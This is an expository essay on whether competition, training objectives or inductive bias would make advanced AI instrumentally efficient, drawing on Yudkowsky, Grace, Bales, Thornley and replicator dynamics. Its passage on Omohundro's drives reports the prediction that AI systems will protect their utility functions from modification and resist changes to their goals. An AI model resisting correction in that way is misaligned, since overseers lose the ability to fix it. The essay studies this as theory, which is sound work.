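# Competition and inductive bias as explanations of instrumentally efficient AI

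## What instrumental efficiency is and what could produce it

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer when the observer cannot think of a better way for the agent to achieve its goals. The term comes from writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, and is used there mainly in prediction. People often argue about what a very capable AI system would do by attributing a plan to it and reasoning from that plan. If the system is efficient and someone in the discussion can see a better plan, the argument fails.

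Several things could bring advanced AI systems close to this standard. One explanation is competition, in which agents that waste opportunities lose out to agents that do not. Another is that the learning algorithms behind modern AI lean towards general-purpose goal pursuit even without competition. A simpler explanation is that developers score their systems on tasks during training, and waste lowers the score.

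### The definition and a worked case

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the definition in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an undated page on a wiki about AI alignment. Within a given domain, the agent's strategy must always achieve at least as much utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. (Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome.) Let $U$ be the agent's utility, $s_A$ the strategy it follows, and $S_O$ the set of strategies that observer $O$ can think of in that domain. The agent is efficient relative to $O$ when

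$$\mathbb{E}[U(s_A)] \;\ge\; \max_{s \in S_O} \mathbb{E}[U(s)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible results, weighted by their probability.

Yudkowsky's stock example is an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in the world. Suppose somebody predicts that it will follow strategy X, which yields one million paperclips, and we can think of a strategy Y that yields two million. We should then doubt that the AI will choose X. But we should not conclude that it will choose Y, because there may be a strategy nobody has thought of that yields three million. If the AI does choose X, then either Y has a flaw we missed or X yields more paperclips than we estimated. The best strategy we can think of gives us a lower bound on the agent's expected performance, but tells us little about which action it will take.

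An ordinary player facing a modern chess program is already in this position. The program will make no mistake that such a player can understand as a mistake. When it moves somewhere surprising, the player should conclude that the expected move was worse than it looked, or that the program is about to do very well. Now replace the ordinary player with a grandmaster who has hours to think. On Yudkowsky's account the verdict changes, because an apparent blunder by a program far stronger than any human could still be a real one. (That remark may not hold for current engines.)

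Strength and efficiency are different measures. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts both on a scale of ability relative to humans. The scale starts with the chess computers of 1966, which could do nothing a human master couldn't, and moves on to those of 1986, which were weaker than a master but could make surprising moves. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is efficient relative to everyone but not superhuman, because people can play the game perfectly too.

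Efficiency therefore comes in degrees, since the observer can be weaker or stronger and the domain narrower or wider. The definition says "always", but an experiment can measure how often an observer finds a better plan and how much the agent loses by not following it. The extreme case, efficiency relative to all of humanity in every domain, is more than most arguments need. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists it as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for an AI to use any tactic that a human can think of. In the discussion beneath the definition, a commenter objected that neither the safety problem nor economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter than humans in every way. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. So an explanation needs to account for near-efficiency in domains that matter.

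### Coherence, goal-directedness and capability

Three other properties are easy to confuse with efficiency. The first is coherence. An agent is coherent when its choices and beliefs satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which rule out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent agent acts as an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines such an agent using decision trees, which map the choices and chance events that lead to each final outcome. An agent is an expected utility maximiser if there is some utility function over outcomes such that, in any decision tree, the agent follows a strategy with at least as much expected utility as any other available strategy.

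Tarsney's trees specify the options and the probabilities, whereas a real agent has to think up its options and estimate its chances. It can do both badly while remaining consistent, so meeting this condition doesn't guarantee efficiency, even though the condition covers every available strategy and not only those the observer can think of. For example, a beginner at chess may rank the moves he considers consistently but overlook the one that wins.

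Efficiency also does not require full coherence. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the example of an agent that assigns a probability to a theorem, then a higher probability to the theorem and a helpful lemma both being true, because thinking about the lemma makes the theorem look more likely. This is incoherent, since two claims can never be more probable together than either is alone. A human could spot the violation, but if nobody can turn it into a loss for the agent, removing it is not worth even a little computing power, and the human still cannot name a better plan for the agent. Other kinds of incoherence do cause losses. For example, an agent with circular preferences over cities may pay for taxi after taxi and end up where it started.

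Goal-directedness is the tendency to bring about certain outcomes across varied situations, by whatever means work. A chess beginner who tries hard to win is goal-directed but inefficient. For the reverse case, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses an objection from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, about a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature is coherent under a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. It is also efficient, because nobody can suggest a better way to twitch in exactly that manner, yet it doesn't seem goal-directed.

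The twitching creature example shows a gap in the definition. "By the agent's own preferences" is meaningful only if we can identify those preferences from something other than the behaviour we are judging. Grace proposes looking inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happily passing the time; the other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the situations inside differ, so we should expect different things to happen later. I think this is the right answer in principle, but it is far easier to apply to a chess program, whose goal is set by the rules, than to a system that talks about many goals and wasn't built for any particular one.

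Capability, finally, is what a system is able to do, as opposed to what it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with a formula. Call the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does its policy, and call the total reward it collects on a task its return. Let $a$ be the average return of the system's actual policy, $r$ the average return of a policy that acts at random, and $f$ the highest average return that any policy could reach with the system's abilities. Goal-directedness is then

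$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{a - r}{f - r}$$

which is the share of the way from random action to full use of its abilities that the system covers. Suppose random action earns 10, the system earns 16, and full use of its abilities would earn 18. Its goal-directedness is 6/8, or 0.75. If it earned the full 18 it would score 1, and an observer who knew of a plan worth 25 would still find it inefficient. Efficiency takes both abilities that match the observer's and the disposition to use them. The disposition can be missing: most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements of a block's height when measuring was only one step in building a tower.

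### How training produces a policy

In most modern AI systems, a neural network encodes the policy. The network is a large mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). An algorithm called gradient descent sets these parameters by calculating which small change to each one would improve the network's score, known as the training objective, then making those changes and repeating the process many times.

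Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and its score rises when it gives a high probability to the fragment that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely.

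The score often doesn't determine which policy training will reach. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for carrying parcels to the exit, which is in the north wall throughout training. One policy heads north. Another is a bundle of context-specific heuristics, narrow rules such as "turn left at the red shelf". A third looks for the exit, plans a path to it, and finds a way round anything that blocks the path. All three may earn the same reward in training, but if somebody then moves the exit to the east wall, only the third will still carry parcels there efficiently. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learning algorithm reach one policy rather than another with the same score, including the network's architecture, the starting values of its parameters, and the size of the steps that gradient descent takes.

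### Three routes to coherence, and a missing distinction

Grace points out that coherence arguments do not change agents by themselves. Some process has to act on the agents, and she names three: an agent may reform its own preferences, the process that creates it may favour coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace's example of self-reform is an assistant program that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay \$5 a week, upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts \$1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for less than it could have had for \$5. If the program prefers to keep money, that preference gives it a reason to change how it makes such choices, and its makers and users have the same reason to change it. Grace worked out only this first route in detail. She expected the other two to be similar but said she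 had not thought them through, which matters here because explanations of AI behaviour rely mostly on those two.

She was also careful not to overstate the strength of these forces. Humans still give incoherent answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no single utility function, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Computers do some things that took evolution that long to produce, so the comparison does not settle much. Even a coherent agent may be inefficient, because coherence removes the waste of working against oneself but does not supply options the agent never thought of.

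An AI could become instrumentally efficient through the process that makes it, which in Grace's words means "explicit design, or selection procedures directed at success". With neural networks, engineers design the objective and the architecture but leave the policy to training, and at that point this explanation divides into two.

Suppose the warehouse robot sometimes carries a parcel past the exit and back again. The detour reduces its reward, so gradient descent makes it less likely. The training objective explains this improvement without competition or an inductive bias towards general goal pursuit. But the objective doesn't distinguish "head north" from "look for the exit", because both score the same. If training produces a robot that looks for the exit, the explanation has to be inductive bias.

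The usual contrast between competition and inductive bias leaves out the training objective, so evidence for the objective can be mistaken for evidence for either. A system that performs very well on the tasks it trained on may show only that training works. How much the objective explains, and how much is left to inductive bias, also depends on the training data. If exits appear in every wall during training, "head north" no longer scores as well as a policy of finding the exit. A developer who trains on thousands of varied tasks is using the objective to rule out policies that, on a narrow task, only inductive bias could have ruled out.

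### Selection with and without rivals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection from competition, which writers on AI often treat as one thing. It defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by determining which characteristics thrive and which disappear. It names gradient descent on a training objective as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. A network that learns alone to predict text is under strong selection pressure but has no rival. Competitive pressure exists because agents, or their makers, gain at one another's expense, and the paper notes that it can be present even where no adaptation is possible. For example, two trading programs with fixed code compete if they chase the same profits, but neither improves as a result.

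Competition can affect an AI system at three points. One is during training, most directly through self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so each weakness it fixes gives its opponent a harder test. Hammond and colleagues say self-play was critical to the success of superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo.

Competition can also occur among developers, who replace models that perform badly after release and whose customers can go elsewhere. This competition affects a model's parameters only indirectly, by leading companies to change their data, objective or architecture, or to drop a model. Competition may therefore be the reason a developer trains for efficiency, while the objective and the inductive bias are the means. In that case, the explanations are compatible.

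Finally, competition can occur among deployed agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports a laboratory version in which language-model agents answer arithmetic problems in a market. The agents differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede an agent's work, and offspring inherit only the prompt from their parents. The network stays the same, so selection acts only on the instructions.

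None of this guarantees that the winners will be efficient. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that one type of agent might outcompete another because consumers prefer it or because it exploits the other strategically. The paper also calls the effect of competition on which agents firms train and deploy an important question for economists to answer.

### The thesis that powerful agents will be highly optimised

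Yudkowsky has a more general argument that does not depend on which of these pressures is at work. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (a wiki entry of December 2015), he and alexei (a username) argue that any agent with enough cognitive power to matter to humanity's survival will have been subject to strong and general optimisation pressures. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of producing a powerful agent tend to involve such pressures, and a powerful agent would go on to apply them to itself. The version that Yudkowsky and Bagiński edited in November 2025 keeps the argument essentially unchanged.

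The entry also describes an exception, in which developers might run known algorithms with a great deal of computing power and then somehow prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or creating other agents. For this exception to hold, both supporting arguments must fail at once, and according to the entry, self-optimisation is the harder of the two to block.

The exception is hard to apply to present-day language models. They fit it because their developers put large amounts of computing power into a known learning algorithm, but they also fit the thesis, since that algorithm is gradient descent, which optimises the network intensely. Much depends on whether this optimisation counts as "general". Pressure that acts only on the training tasks guarantees nothing about other tasks, and whether its effects extend to them depends on inductive bias.

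Even a highly optimised agent need not be coherent, let alone efficient. The Arbital page on optimisation and coherence claims only that sufficiently strong and general optimisation should eliminate the violations that humans could predict in advance, on the ground that any violation large enough to be worth noticing is also damaging enough to be worth removing. It allows that some kind of optimisation could produce a powerful agent but leave a particular incoherence in place, provided that the agent's own internal optimisation does not remove it either. Tarsney is more doubtful. He adopts expected utility maximisation because it is standard in the field, but calls it a substantive assumption about instrumental rationality. He is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will penalise, and so eliminate, agents that depart from it and expose themselves to sure losses.

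## What inefficient choices cost an agent

Competition can remove wasteful agents only if waste leaves them worse off. The explanation from inductive bias also depends on such a loss, because a general way of pursuing goals improves on narrow habits only where the habits would waste something. Writers on AI usually demonstrate the loss with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together are guaranteed to leave it worse off. An agent that would accept such a series is called exploitable.

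### A taxi ride and a switch

Yudkowsky works through two cases on the Arbital page about optimisation and coherence. In one, which he adapted from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It starts in Berkeley and pays \$50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another \$50 to go on to San Jose, and a third \$50 to return to Berkeley. It has spent \$150 and is back where it started. We may not be able to tell which city the agent "really" wants, but as long as it prefers more money to less, staying in Berkeley would have been better.

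This trap works on an agent that considers one ride at a time. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work out that it would take the last taxi from San Jose, so leaving San Francisco means ending up in Berkeley with \$100 less. It would rather be in San Francisco, so it stops there, having spent \$50 on a move it wanted. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on agents that know every offer in advance, and philosophers have built more elaborate ones to do this.

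The other case uses a version of the Allais paradox, with two pairs of gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of \$1 million | Chance of \$5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 2A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2B | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of \$1 million be 1, and the utility of \$5 million be $v$. Choosing 1A requires $1 > 0.9v$, so $v$ must be below about 1.11. Choosing 2B requires $0.09v > 0.1$, so $v$ must be above about 1.11. No utility function fits both choices.

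Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch that determines whether the agent plays 2A or 2B. Two ten-sided dice will then give a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays \$1 million on 90 to 99, and 2B pays \$5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B. The first die then comes up 9. The agent now faces a certain \$1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of \$5 million if it is at B. These are gambles 1A and 1B, so the agent pays a second penny to move the switch back.

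If the first die shows anything but a 9, the agent wins nothing under either setting and has wasted one penny. If it shows a 9, the agent has spent two pennies to return to the original setting. It loses money in every case, but the average loss of 1.1 cents is trivial next to the prizes. A money pump proves that some waste is possible, but the amount depends on how much the agent will pay for each trade and how often it receives the right series of offers.

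### The four axioms

Both agents violate an axiom of expected utility theory. The axioms apply to prospects, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation $A \succ B$ means that the agent strictly prefers prospect $A$ to prospect $B$, and $A \succeq B$ means that it either prefers $A$ or is indifferent. The gamble $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

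- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$. The agent will give up $B$ for a good enough chance of $A$, but not for a poor one.
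- Independence: if $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of the same third prospect to both sides does not change the ranking.

The taxi passenger violates transitivity, and the agent at the switch violates independence. 2A is a 10% chance of playing 1A and a 90% chance of nothing, and 2B is the same but with 1B in place of 1A. Under independence, anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should therefore prefer 2A to 2B.

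If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, a representation theorem guarantees that there is a utility function $U$ such that $A \succeq B$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}[U(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(B)]$. The agent then behaves as an expected utility maximiser, whether or not it calculates any utilities. But the theorem does not involve trades or losses, so predicting that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms requires a further argument.

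### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) reconstructs that argument from three premises. The first, exploitability, is that for each axiom, somebody can lead an agent that violates it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. The second, avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Together with the representation theorem, these two premises entail that advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser. The third, informativeness, is that knowing this helps us predict what the AI will do, since otherwise the conclusion would be true but useless.

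The effort that goes into building AI supports avoidance. Developers work to make their systems more capable, and they keep and improve the most capable ones while the others fall out of use. AI may also help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all this effort should make systems less exploitable. Bales thinks the argument has some force, but he rejects all three premises as they stand.

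Exploitability does not justify continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents who violate it. The nearest thing to one starts with an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but will not risk $C$ for any chance of $A$, however high. Let $A^-$ be $A$ minus one penny, and suppose the agent still prefers $A^-$ to $B$. By transitivity, it also prefers $A^-$ to every gamble between $A$ and $C$. It will therefore pay a penny to avoid any risk of $C$, whether 10% or 0.01%. But the agent gets something it values for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss.

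Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI would always avoid it. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed price for any reduction in the chance of it, however small. But a swindler who offered the AI infinite value for £100 might not get the money, because the AI would consider whether this was the best use of £100. Among other repairs, Bales suggests dropping continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption that no money-pump argument supports. The lack of such an argument seems tolerable for most predictions, since it matters only for agents that give some outcomes absolute priority over others.

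### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the more serious problem. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, begins by distinguishing indifference from an inability to compare. An agent choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding one more bill to either pot will make it prefer that pot. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but it may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

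Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to losses. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between the two together and the album. It might swap them for the album. If it also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, it might then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require it to make either trade. Thornley's agent can protect itself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards from them.

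Thornley's title refers to the theorems that people cite when they claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid such losses. Representation theorems do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that somebody can construct a set of bets that is sure to cost an agent money, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A commenter objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term more loosely, for any result that links a way of harming oneself to a kind of inconsistency. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about the egg and the album, because an agent can avoid every sure loss there without having complete preferences.

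*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) extends the result. It distinguishes a forcing money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose, from a non-forcing one, in which they only permit it to. Petersen proves that if no cycle in an agent's preferences contains a strict preference, the agent can avoid the forcing kind without any foresight, as long as the trades involve no chance. The agent has to plan to avoid the non-forcing kind. Under Petersen's rule, it picks, from the plans acceptable to it now, one that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. An agent that reasons backwards with this rule avoids foreseeable losses even when the results of its choices are uncertain.

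A worry remains that the rule will gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, until the agent acts as if they were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was free to choose either at the start. He also proves that some gaps are never filled, even when agents are unaware of some of their future options. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule only moves the problem to the first step, when the agent commits to a plan.

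Bales gives the gaps less weight than Thornley does. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to model how an AI behaves, whereas Thornley asks whether it will really decide by maximising expected utility. Bales does not develop the point, but both could be right. In a series of trades that involve no chance, an agent that follows Thornley's policy ends up with something that a complete ranking could also have put first, so an observer who sees only the result may be unable to tell whether the agent has a complete ranking. But the observer would find the result harder to predict, because different complete rankings put different options first.

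*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) represents an agent's incomplete preferences with a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent behaves like a committee that prefers one option to another only when every member agrees. It can do this without losing money, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. If training tends to produce agents with one complete ranking, the explanation has to come from the training objective or from inductive bias.

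### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah and others object to informativeness on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching creature illustrates. Bales shows how this works for an agent that looks irrational. It swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. An observer can still describe it as preferring a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. These preferences concern different outcomes at different times, so they don't form a cycle. Grace gives a more familiar example, in which somebody pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this person, because they wanted to spend a few days in Paris.

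The objection is logically correct. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace suggests that coherence can matter by making some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it rules none out. An agent whose preferences conflict, like the deadlocked couple in the parked car, also has a reason to change even if an observer can make sense of its behaviour, and the change will probably affect what it does.

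Grace also guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will end up with preferences that resemble its old ones but conflict less. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a taste for some exact sequence of red and blue purchases, or a wish to ride a dolphin. Less conflict means less waste, just as a company with one chief executive wastes less than one that cycles through three with different plans. On her account, then, coherence tends to make an agent more goal-directed, provided that it started with something like ordinary goals.

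This reply depends largely on Grace's expectation that AI systems will start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. That seems reasonable for systems that developers train on such measures, but the reason to expect it is how developers build AI, and money pumps add no further reason. Bales reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that to predict anything from expected utility theory, we must first restrict the utility functions that an AI might have, for example to those that give one unit for every chess game won, whenever and wherever it is won. That takes substantive knowledge about AI. The argument was originally attractive because it seemed to need hardly any such knowledge, and Bales wonders whether the knowledge might prove more useful than the theory.

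### Whether immunity is worth the price

Even where a money pump exists, Bales doubts that advanced AI will become immune to it. Being exploitable hurts an agent only if the losing trades take place. To arrange them, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the means. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Events can also lead an agent through a losing cycle by accident, but Bales points out that this justifies protection only against the cycles that are likely to arise.

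Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection against a determined exploiter. Fraudsters give their victims false information, investors profit from knowing more than the other side, and states use threats. These methods all work on a perfect expected utility maximiser. An exploiter who can't use one method can usually switch to another.

The costs are of three kinds:

- Effort spent on removing inconsistencies is not available for anything else, such as improving the AI's understanding of financial markets.
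- Maximising expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation when an agent distinguishes the possible states of the world finely enough. It can use coarser distinctions or approximate the answer, but then it either misses detail or falls short of full coherence.
- When one AI designs another, it may not like the goals of a fully coherent successor.

If somebody offers our taxi passenger the full circle once in a thousand days, its circular preferences cost it about 15 cents a day on average. It should remove them if that costs less than 15 cents a day in computing power and lost opportunities, and otherwise leave them alone. If every taxi driver in California knows about the preferences, the average loss is much higher. Bales mentions that AI systems might be more exposed than people because an adversary could get hold of an AI's source code.

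Two further observations weaken the link between optimisation and immunity to exploitation. Successful institutions can be exploitable, as when company boards vote in cycles. And according to research that Bales cites, humans violate the axioms in various ways that many other animals mostly avoid. This may be because a more intelligent creature has finer-grained preferences about a more detailed picture of the world, which gives those preferences more ways to conflict. Bales does not regard either observation as decisive. The comparison with animals seems an especially weak guide to efficiency, since consistency alone does not make an agent efficient.

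He concludes only that pressure against exploitation will make advanced AI resemble an expected utility maximiser more closely than it otherwise would. The resemblance should be closest in situations the AI is likely to encounter, especially those where exploitation is a serious risk.

### Violations that humans could predict

Yudkowsky's claim was always weaker than the avoidance premise. He accepts on the Arbital page that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, and considers two claims that could still hold. One is that highly optimised agents will strictly obey some standard of rationality suited to limited computing power. He finds this plausible, but nobody knows what the standard is. The other is the claim about violations that humans could predict, for which he gives a further reason: if a violation is simple enough for humans to foresee, the agent has enough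 computation to remove it. He prefers to base practical conclusions on the second claim.

It is very close to the claim that such agents will be efficient relative to humans, at least where inconsistency causes the waste. Anyone who can foresee that the agent will ride in a circle can also name a better plan, which is to stay in Berkeley. Removing the circle doesn't require the concept of transitivity. A reinforcement learner that pays for circular rides collects less reward than one that stays at home, and a programmer who sees the taxi bills will want to fix the program.

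Bales treats a version of this claim, that an AI is immune to the forms of exploitation humans could manage, as one of the more defensible fallbacks. Bales and Yudkowsky still disagree about how much inconsistency will remain. Yudkowsky may be too optimistic about how easily violations can be removed, since noticing one can be far easier than removing it. This is particularly true in a neural network, where preferences are spread across a huge number of parameters and adjusting one preference may disturb others. And if Bales is right about how rarely exploitation is worthwhile, Yudkowsky's exception for harmless violations, like the one with the theorem and the lemma, applies to many cases.

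Bales notes that current methods optimise agents in a training environment, so we might expect coherence mainly in environments that resemble it. Yudkowsky himself advises against relying on advanced agents being coherent. A safe approach to AI development should not fail catastrophically if advanced agents turn out to follow some principle other than maximising expected utility.

### Agents that reform themselves

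An agent might also remove its own inconsistencies. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will then clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk on the subject, transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before each action it has to decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh the two goals, which a utility function provides.

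Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions for the risk of losses to make an agent coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are not clearly defined or easy to inspect. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. Grace concluded that the pressure towards coherence is real but may often be too weak to matter.

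The condition about motivation may not hold. An agent that has just paid for three taxi rides might infer that its preferences need fixing, but it might also infer that losing \$150 is fine, since it approved of each ride. In a note to her earlier essay, Grace says it is not clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, although she guesses that such creatures often do in practice.

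Bales makes the difficulty precise with an AI that prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, and is designing its successor. For the successor to satisfy transitivity, it must lack at least one of these preferences. Say it keeps the preferences for $A$ over $B$ and for $B$ over $C$, and therefore prefers $A$ to $C$. The successor will now pay to get $A$ instead of $C$. But the original AI prefers $C$ to $A$, so from its point of view the successor is spending resources to make things worse. The same problem arises wherever the AI breaks the circle, since each break removes a preference that the AI has. (Bales assumes that the AI cares about which outcome occurs, and not about which system brings it about.)

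This creates a tension within Omohundro's list of tendencies. He expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification, since a successor with different goals would work for something else. But an agent with circular preferences has no utility function yet, and if it protects its existing preferences, it will resist the change that would give it one. Whether it accepts the change presumably depends on whether it would lose more by keeping the circle or by giving up one of the preferences. If it expects to meet many people offering taxi rides, it may do better to accept a successor with slightly different preferences.

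### Who collects the loss

How the \$150 the agent spends on taxis affects its future depends on who loses the money and who gets it. If the reward in training falls with every dollar spent, gradient descent will discourage circular rides, as it does the warehouse robot's detours. Circular rides that never come up in training don't lower the reward, so whether the agent would take them depends on inductive bias.

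After training, someone else may profit from the agent's losses. A trader who discovers that the agent's preferences are circular has a reason to keep making it offers and no reason to correct those preferences. The losses put pressure on the agent's design only if they exhaust its resources, drive away its customers, or lead its developer to discover the problem and retrain it. Slow losses may not have any of these effects.

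Often the money belongs to the person the AI works for, and the pressure is then towards that person's preferences. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay \$13 for a red ball, and an AI that then buys one for \$15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The AI is coherent and has wasted nothing by its own preferences, but the owner has lost money and has good reason to correct it. This pressure would make the AI more coherent only to the extent that the owner is. An AI trained by thousands of users who want different things could come under pressure to be inconsistent.

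## How competition selects among decision rules

A population of agents can become less wasteful even if no agent changes how it behaves, as long as the wasteful ones become rarer. Each agent has a decision rule, which determines what it does in a given situation, and competition affects which rules are common.

### Variation, inheritance and noise

For competition to select among decision rules, agents must follow different rules. The rules must also last, which happens when successful agents grow, copy themselves or are imitated. Finally, some rules must do better than others by enough that luck doesn't outweigh the difference.

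Biologists describe the result with the replicator equation. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and agency, sets it out for organisms that reproduce in fixed generations. Let $p_i$ be the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, let $w_i$ be the average number of offspring that a member of that type leaves (its fitness), and let $\bar w$ be the average fitness of the whole population. The share in the next generation is

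$$p_i' = p_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Now suppose there are only two types, and the better one leaves $1+s$ offspring for every one that the other leaves. Dividing one type's equation by the other's removes the average:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1+s)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the better type by $1+s$. To go from a 1% share to a 99% share, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes $\ln 9801 / \ln(1+s)$ rounds, which is about 924 if $s$ is 1% and 97 if $s$ is 10%. Bacteria go through 924 rounds in a few weeks or months. Firms that reinvest their profits once a year would need 924 years, which is longer than any industry has stayed the same.

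Chance also limits selection. If the next generation is a random draw of $N$ individuals, random variation can outweigh small differences in fitness. Selection acts reliably on a fitness difference $s$ only when $|s|N \ge 1$, so an advantage of 1% needs a population of at least 100. A new rule that starts with a single carrier can die out by chance in a population of any size. If the carrier has an average of 1.01 offspring, it leaves none about 36% of the time.

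The taxi passenger with circular preferences loses an average of 15 cents a day if somebody offers it the full circle once every thousand days. Suppose it otherwise earns \$100 a day, and agents multiply daily in proportion to their earnings. An agent without the circular preferences then has an advantage of 0.15%. Chance would outweigh this advantage in a population smaller than about 670. Even in a larger population, the better agents would need about 6,100 days, or 17 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the total. We should therefore expect the survivors of competition to keep many habits that reduce their earnings only slightly.

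### From surviving firms to maximising firms

The idea that competition leaves only maximisers comes from economics. Economists used it to defend their usual, convenient assumption that firms maximise profit, although real managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that under uncertainty the instruction to maximise profit does not even specify what a manager should do. If one project has a higher average return and another has a smaller spread of possible returns, neither is the profit-maximising choice. The economy nevertheless selects firms by the profits they actually make, whether those profits came from reasoning or luck.

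Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of them planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller changing route.

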